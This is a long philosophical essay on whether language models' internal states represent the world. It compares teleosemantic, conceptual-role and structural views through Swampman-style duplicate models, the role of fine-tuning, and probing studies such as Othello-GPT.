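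Models with identical weights are common in practice, because a company trains a model once and runs copies of it on many machines. A historical theory has to allow these copies to share the original's representational contents, or hardly any chatbot in use would represent anything. The theory can easily allow this, since each copy has its weights because the original had them. If training had gone differently, the copies would have been different too.

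Suppose a disk holds two identical files, one copied from M1 and one produced by a random draw. On this view, only one of them has states about the world. But if someone mixes up their names, no test could show which one, whether it examined the files, compared the models' behaviour or altered their internal states. This isn't absurd, since a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't real money either. But researchers who look inside a model usually hope to find out what its states represent, and on this view, looking inside can never be enough.

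Partial copies are harder to handle for the view that content depends on training history. In one copy of M1, 1% of the weights are overwritten with random numbers that happen to equal the old ones. In the next copy it is 2%, and so on up to 100%, which is in effect Swamp LLM. A trained model's states typically depend on a great many weights, so there is no obvious point in the series at which a state stops being about Paris. A defender of the historical view can reply that content fades gradually, just as a man goes bald gradually. But a balding man looks different at each stage, while these models would all work in exactly the same way.

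### Can fine-tuning make the difference?

Lucky Pre-Training raises a question about real models, because companies have versions of a model from before and after post-training. Søgaard lists the difference between a plain language model and a chatbot trained on feedback among the points on which the standard positions about meaning disagree. If only post-training gives most of a model's states their functions, then most of those states are not about the world until that fairly short final stage of training.

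Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a marginal procedure that adapts a model to particular tasks, should separate states with content from states without it. People wonder whether language models mean anything because the models are so impressive, and he argues that pre-training made them impressive. GPT-3, for example, beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks without any fine-tuning of its own.

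Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that producing impressive output is different from having states with content. Many simple organisms have states that are about their surroundings, and a complex system could do impressive things without any such states. Post-training may add little to a model's abilities and still change what counts as success or failure for its outputs. This is a good reply to the objection as Grindrod states it. His factual premise also seems outdated, given Coelho Mollo and Millière's observation in a later blog post that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

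The reply does not answer a different version of the worry. Suppose that a model learns during pre-training where a small Bolivian town is, and that no judge ever asks about Bolivia. Post-training leaves the model's state for the town unchanged, and it is unclear whether this counts as selecting it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a footnote that the argument holds at least for subjects where the training emphasised accuracy. The model's state for Warsaw might then be about Warsaw, while a state that arose in the same way and plays the same role for the Bolivian town is not about that town.

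Teleosemanticists could avoid this patchwork by saying that post-training selects a general capacity to answer truthfully, and that each stored fact gets its function from the capacity that uses it. They already say something similar about new human concepts. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the model has one such capacity rather than many separate habits. Researchers would have to study the model to find out whether it does.

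Grindrod also argues against relying on pre-training. He imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would plausibly become very good at predicting the next word, so good prediction does not require states that are about the world. This is true, but the text in his example has no connection with the world for the model to pick up, so the example doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text fails to pick up the connections that are there. The experiment by Shai and colleagues even suggests that a model trained on Grindrod's language might track the hidden process that produced it.

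In a less improbable variant of Lucky Pre-Training, developers train a new model only to predict the text of M1's conversations. The new model might answer much as M1 does, although no judge ever rated anything it wrote. Its weights would differ from M1's, but its good answers would not be a coincidence, because post-training shaped the answers M1 gave in those conversations. If copying a file passes on functions, perhaps copying behaviour through text does too. But then ordinary pre-training, which copies the behaviour of people who were trying to say true things, might also pass on functions, and post-training would matter less than Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest.

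### What rival theories imply

Not everyone shares their verdict on Swamp LLM. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends a version of conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. For example, a postage stamp is roughly something that people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. People could recognise a stamp made of clear glass, or one too small to see, even if they had never thought of such things before. If that is how meaning works, one has to work out what a model means from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or training objective.

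M2 has these relations by luck, but they are the same as M1's, so the theory implies that M2 has the same meanings in this sense. On Piantadosi and Hill's account, the past explains how a real model came to have the right relations. People's concepts shaped the text, and a model can recover those concepts from the text, much as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

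The theory explains reference less well. Piantadosi and Hill treat a connection with particular things as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts but not others. That is plausible for "justice" but less so for "Paris". If another planet had a city with exactly the same relations to everything else, conceptual role would not determine which of the two cities M2's state was about. M2 could share M1's meanings, as conceptual role defines them, and still lack the referential grounding that interests Coelho Mollo and Millière.

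Theories of structural correspondence require that a system's states mirror the world and that the system use this match. M2 meets the first condition, since its states mirror the world just as M1's do. For Williams, a model uses the match only if its processing is sensitive to the relations among its states and the match helps to explain why the model succeeds at its tasks.

M2 would meet the first requirement. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular vector to the state for a country. When the researchers added the vector from the question about Poland to the state for China, the model shifted towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this was only part of the mechanism, but it would succeed and fail in the same cases in M2.

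M2 does not meet the second requirement. Williams uses a model's training to determine its tasks, so M2 has none at first. In Lucky Pre-Training, M2's task would be to produce likely text, and its states would more plausibly represent patterns in language than places and people. Williams's theory therefore starts with a model's present structure but depends on its past to define success.

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the philosophical literature, without defending a single theory, and argue that language models meet all of them. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, cause its behaviour, support recognisable patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Neither they nor Piantadosi and Hill nor Williams discuss duplicates, so most of the entries below are applications of their views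 to duplicates.

| View | Copied file | Swamp LLM | Lucky Pre-Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière: causal information and selection | Same contents as the original | No contents until it has some history | Only the contents that pre-training can give |
| Piantadosi and Hill: conceptual role | Same meanings as the original | Same meanings | Same meanings |
| Williams: structural match used in a task | Same contents as the original | None at first, because nothing fixes its tasks | Probably contents about language, not the world |
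| Goldstein and Levinstein: information | Meets the condition | Meets it if a statistical match is enough | Meets the condition |
| Goldstein and Levinstein: causing behaviour, reasoning, structure | Meets all three | Meets all three | Meets all three |
| Goldstein and Levinstein: selection | Meets it through copying | Does not meet it | Meets it for predicting text |

Someone who thinks all five conditions are necessary would deny that Swamp LLM represents anything. Someone who thinks the first four are enough, and interprets the information condition statistically, would say it represents much of what M1 does. The case itself gives neither a reason to change their view.

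For the same reason, the verdict on Swamp LLM is not evidence for Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory. They infer from the theory that M2's states are empty, rather than starting with an independent judgement that they are empty and then explaining it. This is a legitimate way to show what the theory implies, and the result would support the theory if most people agreed with it before hearing the theory. Nobody seems to have surveyed people about this. An opponent who simply finds it obvious that M2 represents Paris has no better evidence.

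### Past selection or present structure

People who discuss AI safety online have described the choice in terms of optimisation. A thing is historically optimised if some process in its past, such as evolution or training, shaped it towards a goal. It is structurally optimised if assuming that it is well suited to a goal helps us predict a great deal about it, whatever its past. Trained models are optimised in both senses, while Swamp LLM and Swampman are only structurally optimised.

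Each option has a drawback. If content requires historical optimisation, Swampman and Swamp LLM have no content at first. If structural optimisation is enough, then a cloud of dust in space that happens to form "1+1=2" seems to mean that one and one make two. A defender of present structure might avoid this by also requiring parts that produce the message and parts that respond to it. M2 meets this requirement, because its earlier layers produce states that later layers use to work out an answer, but the dust does not. The defender would still have to say what the later layers are supposed to do with those states, a question that training history helps answer for M1.

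The philosopher who tells the story picks M2's weights out of all the possible ones, and a stranger suggestion is that this counts as a kind of selection. Nearly every random model would produce nonsense, and the story is about one that doesn't. This explains why the case seems less accidental than it should, but it doesn't give M2 a history, because nobody in the story chose the weights. If choosing an example were enough to give it functions, Davidson would have given Swampman thoughts by describing him.

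Coelho Mollo and Millière now say that the best theory of content for neural networks may differ substantially from the theories philosophers developed for animals. They want any such theory to distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how a state can be in error, identify which internal states carry the content, and help predict what happens when researchers alter those states. M1 and M2 respond to every alteration in the same way, and if both have content, the same internal states would carry it. History could therefore matter only to the first two requirements.

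## Are language models among the systems our concepts were made for?

Naturalists set Swampman aside because he doesn't exist and because people formed the concept of belief without ever meeting anything like him. Only the second reason applies to language models. They exist in great numbers and talk to people every day, but people were attributing beliefs and meanings to one another thousands of years before anyone built one.

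Perhaps training is a kind of selection, so teleosemantics already covers language models. Perhaps it isn't, but the models' internal states still do what beliefs do. In that case, the models would be the plentiful actual exceptions that Papineau admitted would refute his theory. Or perhaps the concept of belief doesn't settle whether language models represent the world, and an intuition that they do is no better evidence than an intuition that they don't.

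### What does training select for?

Even if training counts as selection, models may not represent what people expect them to. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the requirement of a selection history is harder for current models to meet than most discussions admit. It concludes that after pre-training a model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics, or how often words appear together, and that fine-tuning then shifts them towards representing what people believe, as expressed in texts and in raters' judgements of the model's answers. A chatbot's state for Canberra would therefore be about people's beliefs about Canberra, not the city itself.

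Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reached a similar result for an older technique that gives each word a single vector. Mallory draws on Millikan's theory to argue that this vector describes the contexts in which the word appears.

The argument would be similar to the one about Millikan's frog, whose visual state is about food because food made its ancestors' strikes worthwhile. In pre-training, the network's later layers used a state to predict the next word, and the prediction did well when the text continued that way. So the state would be about the text.

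But one can also ask why the text continued that way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a related problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about perception. When someone sees a dog, light from the dog forms an image on the retina, which sets off brain activity. It isn't obvious why that activity should be about the dog rather than the light or the image. For a chatbot the chain is longer, running from Canberra to people's beliefs about it, then to the sentences they write, and then to the statistics of those sentences. According to teleosemantics, a state represents the link that explains why the state was useful, and this may differ from one subject to another.

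Othello-GPT's internal state probably represents the board. Most games soon reach a position that is not in the training records, so a state that tracked only which moves tend to follow which would stop helping. Millière and Buckner report later evidence that the model relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method, but these are still rules for working out what is on the board.

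According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models that learn from text can develop states that mirror geography or the beliefs of characters in a story. In some domains, though, surface statistics are enough to satisfy the training objective, and models rely on patchy rules of thumb. The ICML paper's conclusion about co-occurrence is therefore probably true of some states and false of others, and we can't tell which from the training objective alone.

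Its claim about human beliefs fits training in which people rate a model's answers, but not all training works this way. Companies also train models on programming problems by running the programs they write, and a faulty program fails whatever anyone believes about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and records of movement. They argue that some internal states survive this training because those states help the robot bring about a particular result in the world. A critic could reply that if the training mostly rewards copying a human operator, the states are about what the operator did.

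Fine-tuning may also change less inside a model than the word "redirects" suggests. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training changes how language models read out what they represent. If so, a state for Canberra might stay much the same while later layers start to use it differently. This could still change what the state is about on Millikan's theory, because there a state's content depends on the parts of the system that use it, but the content would change little on a theory that gives more weight to the information the state carries.

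The ICML paper also argues that a system can understand things, and be competent in ways that matter in the world, without having states that are about the world. This is plausible up to a point. A model that represented only engineers' beliefs about steel could help someone build a sound bridge if the engineers were right. If they were all wrong, the bridge might fall even though the model represented their beliefs correctly.

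### A theory for frogs

Cojocariu objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory gained its credibility from its treatment of frogs, bees, and bacteria that navigate by magnetism, none of which use language. Cojocariu argues that three things coincide in these creatures but not in a language model.

| | Frog | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What selection works through | Encounters with flies and predators | Text and people's ratings of text |
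| Where the standard of success comes from | The frog's own need to eat and stay alive | The raters' contact with the world |
| What counts as doing well | Coping with its surroundings | Producing suitable language |

Cojocariu concludes that teleosemantics always had an unstated condition, that selection must work through the creature's own contact with the things its states are about. On this view, nobody noticed the condition because every organism met it.

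Philosophers worked the theory out on animals, but that alone is no reason to limit it to them. Physicists worked out the laws of motion from planets and falling bodies, and engineers rely on them for satellites. Cojocariu has to show that the differences in the table matter, and one of the theory's standard examples suggests that some of them may not. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau discusses monkeys that run into trees when they hear the alarm call for a leopard, look up when they hear the one for an eagle and look down when they hear the one for a snake. A false call harms the monkey that reacts to it, which need not be the caller. So a producer of representations need not be the one that suffers from their errors. The comparison is imperfect, because every monkey is sometimes a listener and can then be harmed by a false call, whereas a chatbot is never at risk in that way.

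Cojocariu also imagines people settling on Mars with a language model trained on Earth. The settlers' language soon changes, since "outside" now means a place where they would die without a suit. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on texts the settlers have written. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states follow text about a world, not the world itself.

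The Mars case shows that a model can't keep up with changes nobody has told it about, but not that the model's states are about nothing. A woman who has been away for thirty years may direct a visitor to a shop that has since closed, and her belief is out of date precisely because it is about that shop. The model's advice about fresh air could be the same kind of mistake. If a settler told a current model that it was on Mars, it would probably advise her to stay indoors.

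A more moderate view is that teleosemantics needs changes. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a conference abstract, says that the theory would have to accept links with the world that run entirely through people, and forms of selection other than natural selection. Its defenders would also have to show that training selected states for tracking the world, and not only for tracking how people represent it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that teleosemantics assumes a system that already makes organised use of its states, so it can't explain how a system comes to represent anything. For language models, researchers have to establish that organisation separately, and experiments that edit a model's internal map or game board have begun to do this.

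Training is probably enough like evolution for teleosemantics to apply to some models. But training settles much less about what a chatbot represents than evolution does about what a frog represents, because people have to work out, subject by subject, what the training rewarded.

### Could language models refute the theory?

If training is not the right kind of selection, language models would count against teleosemantics as Papineau stated it in 2001, but only if their states also play the role of beliefs, which isn't clear. Millière and Buckner describe Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for a belief-like state. It should track the truth, fit consistently with other such states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model says. In a 2024 test, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes that had learned to pick out true statements did worse than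 chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that tends to accompany truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia. This could mean that the models had no stable beliefs, or only that the probes were poor.

A theory can also keep functions while dropping the history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a model's functions come from what people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company offers a chatbot for answering factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if training rewarded only the prediction of text. Each part of the model has the function of doing whatever it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater. Their concrete survived because minerals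 in it formed tiny plates that resist cracking, and forming those plates was the minerals' function even though no Roman could have known it.

This fits what researchers usually want to know, which is why a model succeeds or fails at the tasks people now give it. It also gives a trained model and its lucky duplicate the same contents once people use them for the same purpose. But the contents then vary with the user. Suppose a historian asks a chatbot for facts about Warsaw in the 1920s, while a novelist asks it for rumours that would have sounded right there. The same internal state would seem to be about the city when the historian uses the model and about what readers find convincing when the novelist does. A tool's function can vary in this way, but referential grounding was supposed to be independent of any interpreter, so this account doesn't provide it.

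Functions of this kind would not make language models exceptions to teleosemantics either. Its defenders can trace these functions back to the evolved desires of the people who build and use chatbots, as they did with the silicon implant. The online post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a chain in which evolution optimised the human, who optimised the training algorithm, which optimised the model.

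An actual language model would be an exception only if it had content that came neither from its training nor from anyone's purposes. Every language model in use has been trained, and people use it for something, so it is hard to see how an actual model could show that history doesn't matter. A functionalist can explain the content of its states by what they do now, and a teleosemanticist can explain it by how they came about. Papineau was right to let actual cases count, but actual language models don't help us decide between the two theories. Only an imaginary model like Swamp LLM does that, and Papineau's 2001 argument gives imaginary cases no weight.

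### Have people ever had to decide?

People may be in the same position with "belief" as William James's campers were with "going round", whose meaning they had never needed to decide. Until recently, anything that could discuss Canberra had a body and senses, wanted things, and had learned to talk from the people around it. A language model can discuss Canberra but lacks most of these other features. If the earlier use of "belief" didn't make any of them decisive, then "the model believes that Canberra is the capital" is neither true nor false. Someone who finds it obvious that the model only arranges words has no better evidence than someone who finds it obvious that the model knows what the capital is.

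Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject this kind of neutrality in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), a defence of the view that AI systems have minds. As Millière and Buckner describe it, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have a reliable everyday way of recognising when someone answers a question.
2. When they apply it to language models, they say, and mean literally, that the models answer questions.
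3. So there is a strong initial reason to think that language models do answer questions.
4. Answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions.
5. So there is also a strong initial reason to think that language models have beliefs and intentions.

Much depends on whether a practice that works well on people is also reliable for machines. It works on people partly because people who answer fluently always have beliefs, and whether the same is true of language models is the point in dispute. Blockhead would pass the same everyday test. Ordinary speakers also say, and mean literally, that a cash machine tells them their balance, but nobody concludes that it has beliefs about money. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a cash machine does one small thing, whereas a language model's answers connect with thousands of others. That is a real difference, but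 then the evidence for belief is how well the answers fit together, not the everyday practice of calling them answers.

The argument does draw attention to how people already talk about chatbots. If people keep saying for a generation that chatbots know things and change their minds, the word "belief" may come to cover chatbots, but this would not show that it covered them all along.

Surveys suggest that people's answers about machine minds depend on which machines they are thinking of, as we would expect if the everyday concept of belief gave little guidance. But representation is a theoretical concept. It refers to a state that carries information, guides a system and can be wrong. Researchers can still ask whether a language model has such states, but they can't answer that question by reporting how the model strikes them.

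### Leaving out the human parts

In an earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever proposed a way to extend theories of meaning to machines. Philosophers developed these theories by thinking about people, so the theories may include some features only because people happen to have them. They suggested replacing those features with more general ones. For instance, a theory could drop Kripke's requirement about a speaker's intention and require only that something keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Koch makes a substitution of this kind in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* when he appeals to a model's design.

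Philosophers disagree about what meaning is for, so they have no agreed test of which features of human meaning they can leave out of a general account. Surgeons, by contrast, can replace a heart valve of living tissue with a metal one because they know what the valve is for. Leaving out too few features would restrict meaning to people, but leaving out too many would imply that a photocopier refers to everyone named in the documents it copies. Intuitions about people aren't enough to settle which features are essential, because in people the essential and accidental features always occur together. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that inherited reference does not explain what kind of internal organisation lets that reference guide a model's behaviour.

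The 2026 conference abstract on deep networks is sympathetic to Coelho Mollo and Millière's more radical idea, that neural networks may need a theory of their own, but raises a dilemma. If the new theory again relies on information and selection, it will be a revision of the old one. If it relies on something else entirely, it may no longer support the methods researchers have borrowed from cognitive science to study these networks. A new theory would also have to specify what has the content. Many current products combine a language model with a memory, a search tool and programs it can run, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, to one component or to the whole system.

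A model's content may not match human concepts at all. Training rewards prediction and high ratings, so a model may keep track of whatever helps with those, even though it learned from human writing. For example, a state might respond to rivers, retired politicians and certain legal phrases because similar words tend to follow all three. English has no word for that group, and a researcher looking for a "river" state might find this one and misname it. Similarly, a probe can show that someone could recover a city's latitude and longitude from a model's states, but not that the model itself divides up the world by those coordinates.

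*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five older models with human judgements of meaning. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, but not on every dimension of meaning. Size accounted for only about 16% of the variation in similarity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models understand some things, but in ways radically different from people.

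By contrast, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, implies that models' content should become less strange as they improve. Huh and colleagues measured whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and found that larger and better models agree more, even when one works with text and the other with images. They suggested that all such models are approaching a single description of reality. But Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that large models produce more chance agreement, and that many of the effects disappeared after a correction for this, though some local agreement remained. Landau and Keren also point out that two models could organise their states in the same way even if nothing had determined what those states are about.

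If model content is strange in this way, "Does this state represent Paris?" may be a poor question. The state could be about something that overlaps with Paris in most conversations and differs from it in a few. People who feel sure of either answer would be judging a content that the model doesn't have.

### Describing, discovering and designing

People who disagree about whether language models have beliefs may be trying to do different things. Someone who wants to describe the folk concept of belief needs intuitions, because they are the best evidence of how people apply it. But if most people in a survey denied that chatbots have beliefs, we would learn how people now apply the concept and nothing about what goes on inside a chatbot.

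Researchers looking for a scientific kind need intuitions mainly at the start, to say roughly what they are investigating. Zoologists, for example, did not have to respect the once common belief that whales were fish. Researchers then need to find out whether the members of a group share many features for a common reason. They can start with Papineau's five features of animal representation. Language models have a wide range of internal states, recognise the same thing under many descriptions, and process text in stages. Learning shapes their states during training, though most models do not keep learning this way once in use. It is less clear that they have the fifth feature, behaviour suited to things in the outside world, unless answering a question correctly counts. Language models therefore resemble animals in several relevant ways, but researchers would still have to show that the resemblance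 has a common cause.

Researchers can also design a new concept. In 2025, David Chalmers proposed that they look for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires but need not share every feature of the human versions. People who introduce such a concept can decide what it covers, so nobody's intuition can prove them wrong, but the concept may still explain nothing.

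Intuitions help a designer in a more practical way by showing what people will infer from a word. Someone who hears that a chatbot "believes" a bridge is safe may assume that it would give the same answer to a reworded question tomorrow. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models have representations, but they regard the way models' answers shift with the prompt as a reason to doubt that models have stable beliefs. If readers are likely to draw the wrong conclusion from "believes", a new term may be safer, and a survey is a good way to find out what they conclude.

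## Thought experiments and real experiments without intuitions

People disagree about whether Swampman has beliefs, and philosophers have no neutral way to settle the question, so Richmond leaves it alone. On Richmond's view, the naturalists were right that nobody has shown Swampman to be a real example of a creature with representations. But philosophers can still use him as what Richmond calls an illustration, to help us understand what scientific explanations depend on.

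### Taking one feature away

In Richmond's first example, a student reads explanations of quantum mechanics that mention observers and concludes that quantum effects need conscious minds. A teacher might ask the student to imagine a universe without minds, where a physics laboratory comes into existence by chance and its machines start a standard experiment. The usual theory would predict the readings there as accurately as it does here, so its success can't depend on consciousness. Such a universe may be impossible, but this doesn't matter because the teacher isn't presenting it as an example of real physics.

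The method has three steps:

1. Choose a kind of explanation that works.
2. Pick a feature that may or may not contribute to its success.
3. Imagine that the feature is missing, and work out whether the explanation would still succeed to the same degree and in the same way.

If an explanation would still work without a feature, it doesn't depend on that feature. Richmond adds that anyone who defines scientific kinds by their role in explanations, as teleosemanticists recommend, should leave such a feature out of the definition.

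Neuroscientists reason in the same way about brain damage. Some people with damage to both sides of a region called the lateral occipital-temporal cortex have trouble recognising objects but can still reach for and grasp them. Researchers inferred that healthy people use this region for recognition and not for grasping. It would be silly to reject this inference because a damaged brain is not a healthy one. Richmond thinks that when Swampman serves as an illustration, it is equally irrelevant that he and other people don't belong to the same real kind.

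Other experiments change an animal's surroundings. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported in 1959 that a frog will starve among food that doesn't move, but will leap at almost any small object that moves like an insect. Later researchers offered toads dummy prey cut out of cardboard. Unlike Swampman, who is a physical duplicate of Davidson, a cardboard worm lacks most of the original's features, so researchers can use it to find out which ones the toad responds to.

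These experiments can mislead, and Richmond draws two safeguards from them. The first is to rule out compensation. If a patient grasps objects normally because another part of the brain has taken over, the damaged part may still have mattered. The second is to make sure that removing a feature hasn't added a new resource. When Brittney Hartle and Laurie Wilcox studied how people judge depth from the slight difference between the two eyes' views, their participants could do the task without that difference, but only because they had noticed accidental clues in the images that a single eye could use.

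### Two laboratories

Richmond applies the method to history by imagining that Davidson is sent to one cognitive neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another. Neither laboratory knows which man it has. Each scans its subject's brain, times his reactions, and models how he remembers things and finds his way around.

Richmond sees no way in which the laboratory with Swampman would do worse. Its models would predict his behaviour just as well, reveal as much about how his brain produces it, and be just as useful to a doctor. The laboratory is unlikely to be making up for his missing history of selection in some other way, because it doesn't know it has Swampman and so has no reason to work differently. His short history in the swamp also adds nothing that would help explain his memory. Explanations that mention representations therefore don't seem to rely on a history of selection.

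This clearly improves on the original argument because readers have to predict what scientists would find instead of deciding whether Swampman really thinks. Richmond compares this to predicting how one's mother would react to news of a fight. Readers still have to judge what makes an explanation successful, but they can check that judgement against what scientists do.

The blind trial is flawed, however, because it hides the subjects' pasts from both laboratories, so neither could use that information even if it would help. This is like testing whether fingerprints help detectives by hiding them from two teams and noting that both did equally well. A fairer trial would also include a laboratory that knew its subject's history. Richmond could reply that scientists usually know little about how the abilities they study evolved, and manage well anyway. This is probably true of most research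 on human memory. In research on frogs, it helps to know what frogs eat, but knowing what they eat today would help about as much as knowing what their ancestors ate.

It also matters whether a successful explanation has to be true. If one art historian examined a Vermeer, another examined a perfect forgery, and both wrote that Vermeer painted the picture, the second would be wrong. If having a representation requires a history, the report on Swampman is wrong in the same way, however well it predicts his behaviour. Richmond could fairly ask why cognitive scientists should want a concept that makes their best model of someone false without affecting anything they do with the model.

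That question has more force if the concept's main purpose is to explain behaviour. Davidson's example of sunburn suggests that a concept can have other purposes. A doctor can give the same explanation for peeling skin whether the sun or a lamp burned it, so the explanation needs only the concept of a burn. The concept of sunburn is still useful to someone who wants to avoid another sunburn. Teleosemanticists would have to identify a similar purpose for a historical concept of representation.

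### What a teleosemanticist can say

One reply is that scientists in the laboratory with Swampman would have nothing to explain. On Shea's view, representations help to explain success and failure, and a creature can succeed only if it has ends. If ends come from past selection, Swampman has none when he arrives. Richmond answers in a footnote that scientists also explain patterns of behaviour, such as how an animal forages or why it gets from one place to another more often than it would by chance. These patterns exist whether or not anyone calls them successes.

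The answer works less well for mistakes, though it covers many of them. Suppose Swampman says that a straight stick in a glass of water is bent, then pulls it out and takes back what he said. The laboratory's researchers have good reason to call his first answer an error, even if they know nothing about his past. Shea's imaginary Misser is a harder case because it never corrects itself, and its movements fit both a poor catcher and an expert at near misses. So Richmond's argument is stronger for creatures that check and correct what they do than for simple systems.

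Another reply is that cognitive science looks for generalisations that cover whole species, or as many creatures as possible, and needs historical kinds to find them. Richmond objects that scientists also build models and solve particular problems, and that kinds defined without history may support generalisations too. This seems right for a laboratory studying one man, but it is less convincing as an answer to Papineau's later question about why the same group of abilities has evolved in so many separate lineages. An answer to that question has to mention selection, but it is debatable whether it also has to define representation by selection.

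Another objection is that Swampman soon acquires a history. By the time he reaches the laboratory he has learned a few things and avoided drowning, and many teleosemanticists count learning and survival as selection. Lalor's requirement is especially easy to meet, since a structure behind the content need only persist because of the kind of cause that gives it a function. Richmond answers that we can send Swampman to the laboratory sooner, because nothing in the thought experiment depends on how long he has been alive. Richmond also argues that if a few minutes of learning can support the explanation as well as millions of years of evolution did, it is unclear why evolution is part of the theory at all.

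The first answer is better. A teleosemanticist can reply to the second that either sort of history is enough, just as someone can pay for lunch with money she earned or money she inherited. That some people inherit their money doesn't show that earning is irrelevant to having it. But under the first answer, the theory still has to account for a Swampman whose behaviour scientists could explain in his first minute, when he has hardly any history of either sort.

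Richmond also explains why a fantastic case can be better than a real one. Peters made a similar point using a creature with a new mutation, but a defender of teleosemantics can always suggest that the new trait gets its function from an older mechanism. Swampman has no older mechanisms, so he rules out this reply and gives philosophers the kind of control that a biologist gets from using a cardboard worm.

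### A trained model and its duplicate

The blind trial is simpler with language models, because a laboratory can receive one as a file. Suppose one laboratory gets a trained chatbot and the other gets its Swamp LLM, whose randomly generated weights happen to be identical. If they use the same prompts and software, both laboratories must get exactly the same results from probes and edits.

Richmond's safeguards are easy to satisfy here because the two models carry out the same calculations, so neither can compensate for anything or use a new resource. But the result is also less informative than a lesion study's. A neurologist doesn't know in advance whether a patient will still be able to grasp a cup, whereas the match between the two models follows from the description of the case. The trial shows that no explanation based only on weights and prompts can depend on training history. We still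 need to find out which explanations researchers give, and whether those that mention content are based only on weights and prompts.

Some explanations concern a particular answer. A researcher may explain why a model outputs "Oslo is north of Rome" by pointing to states that carry the two latitudes and a later step that compares them. The explanation works equally well for the model's duplicate. A teleosemanticist can object that the explanation only needs the states to correlate with the latitudes and the later step to use them, and that calling the states *representations* adds nothing unless one of them could be wrong.

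Explanations of mistakes are therefore a better test. Suppose both models place Oslo south of Rome because the same state has the wrong value. An engineer who wants correct answers would call this a fault and repair both models in the same way. The standard comes from the person asking, who wants to know where Oslo is, so the engineer doesn't need to know whether the state has failed at a job that training gave it. Training records could help show whether the trained model has poor information or has learned to agree with users, but a researcher could answer the same question about the duplicate without such records, by varying the opinions in the prompts.

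Researchers also want to know why a model has the weights it has, and that explanation doesn't apply to the duplicate. Trott argues in *How a model got its weights* that a science of language models has to include their training. For example, Tyler Chang and colleagues found that early in training, small models' predictions are most like those of a program that uses only how common each word is. Later, their predictions come to resemble those of programs that also use the previous word, then the previous two, and so on. The duplicate has no such history, because its weights are a coincidence.

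Another study that Trott describes combines history with something like lesions to examine how models tell the meat in "marinated lamb" from the animal in "friendly lamb". In a small model, certain attention heads, the parts that pass information between words, began to respond to words like "marinated" and "friendly" at about the time the model began to separate the two meanings. When the researchers disrupted these heads, the model did worse. The damage was less severe in larger models because other heads did similar work. Brain researchers face the same problem of compensation. Disrupting the heads would have the same effect in a duplicate, but the duplicate would have no record of how they developed. That record supports a claim about what the heads do, but it doesn't show that they do it because they have that past.

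Richmond sets aside explanations of how a system came to be the way it is, just as he sets aside the evolution of the brain. A teleosemanticist may feel that this excludes exactly the cases where history matters. But even these historical explanations seem to need a notion of content that doesn't depend on selection. Macdonald's problem about evolution also applies to training, because training can strengthen a state for tracking Oslo's latitude only if the state already tracks it to some extent.

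### Othello-GPT before and after training

In *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024), Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues propose putting virtual agents in virtual worlds to make thought experiments about representation more rigorous. Neural network researchers have already made somewhat similar comparisons, usually for other reasons. They can't build a Swamp LLM, but they can compare a network before and after training, or write a network's weights directly instead of training it.

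Othello-GPT is an early example. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained version. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another version on data that excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

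They then used probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Probes on the untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time, since even random weights preserve some information about the moves played. Probes on the trained network were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer.

A powerful enough probe could read off the list of moves and calculate the board itself, as Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The untrained network is a useful control for this. Probes of the same type did far worse on it than on the trained network, so the trained network must have done much of the calculation already.

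Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. They altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

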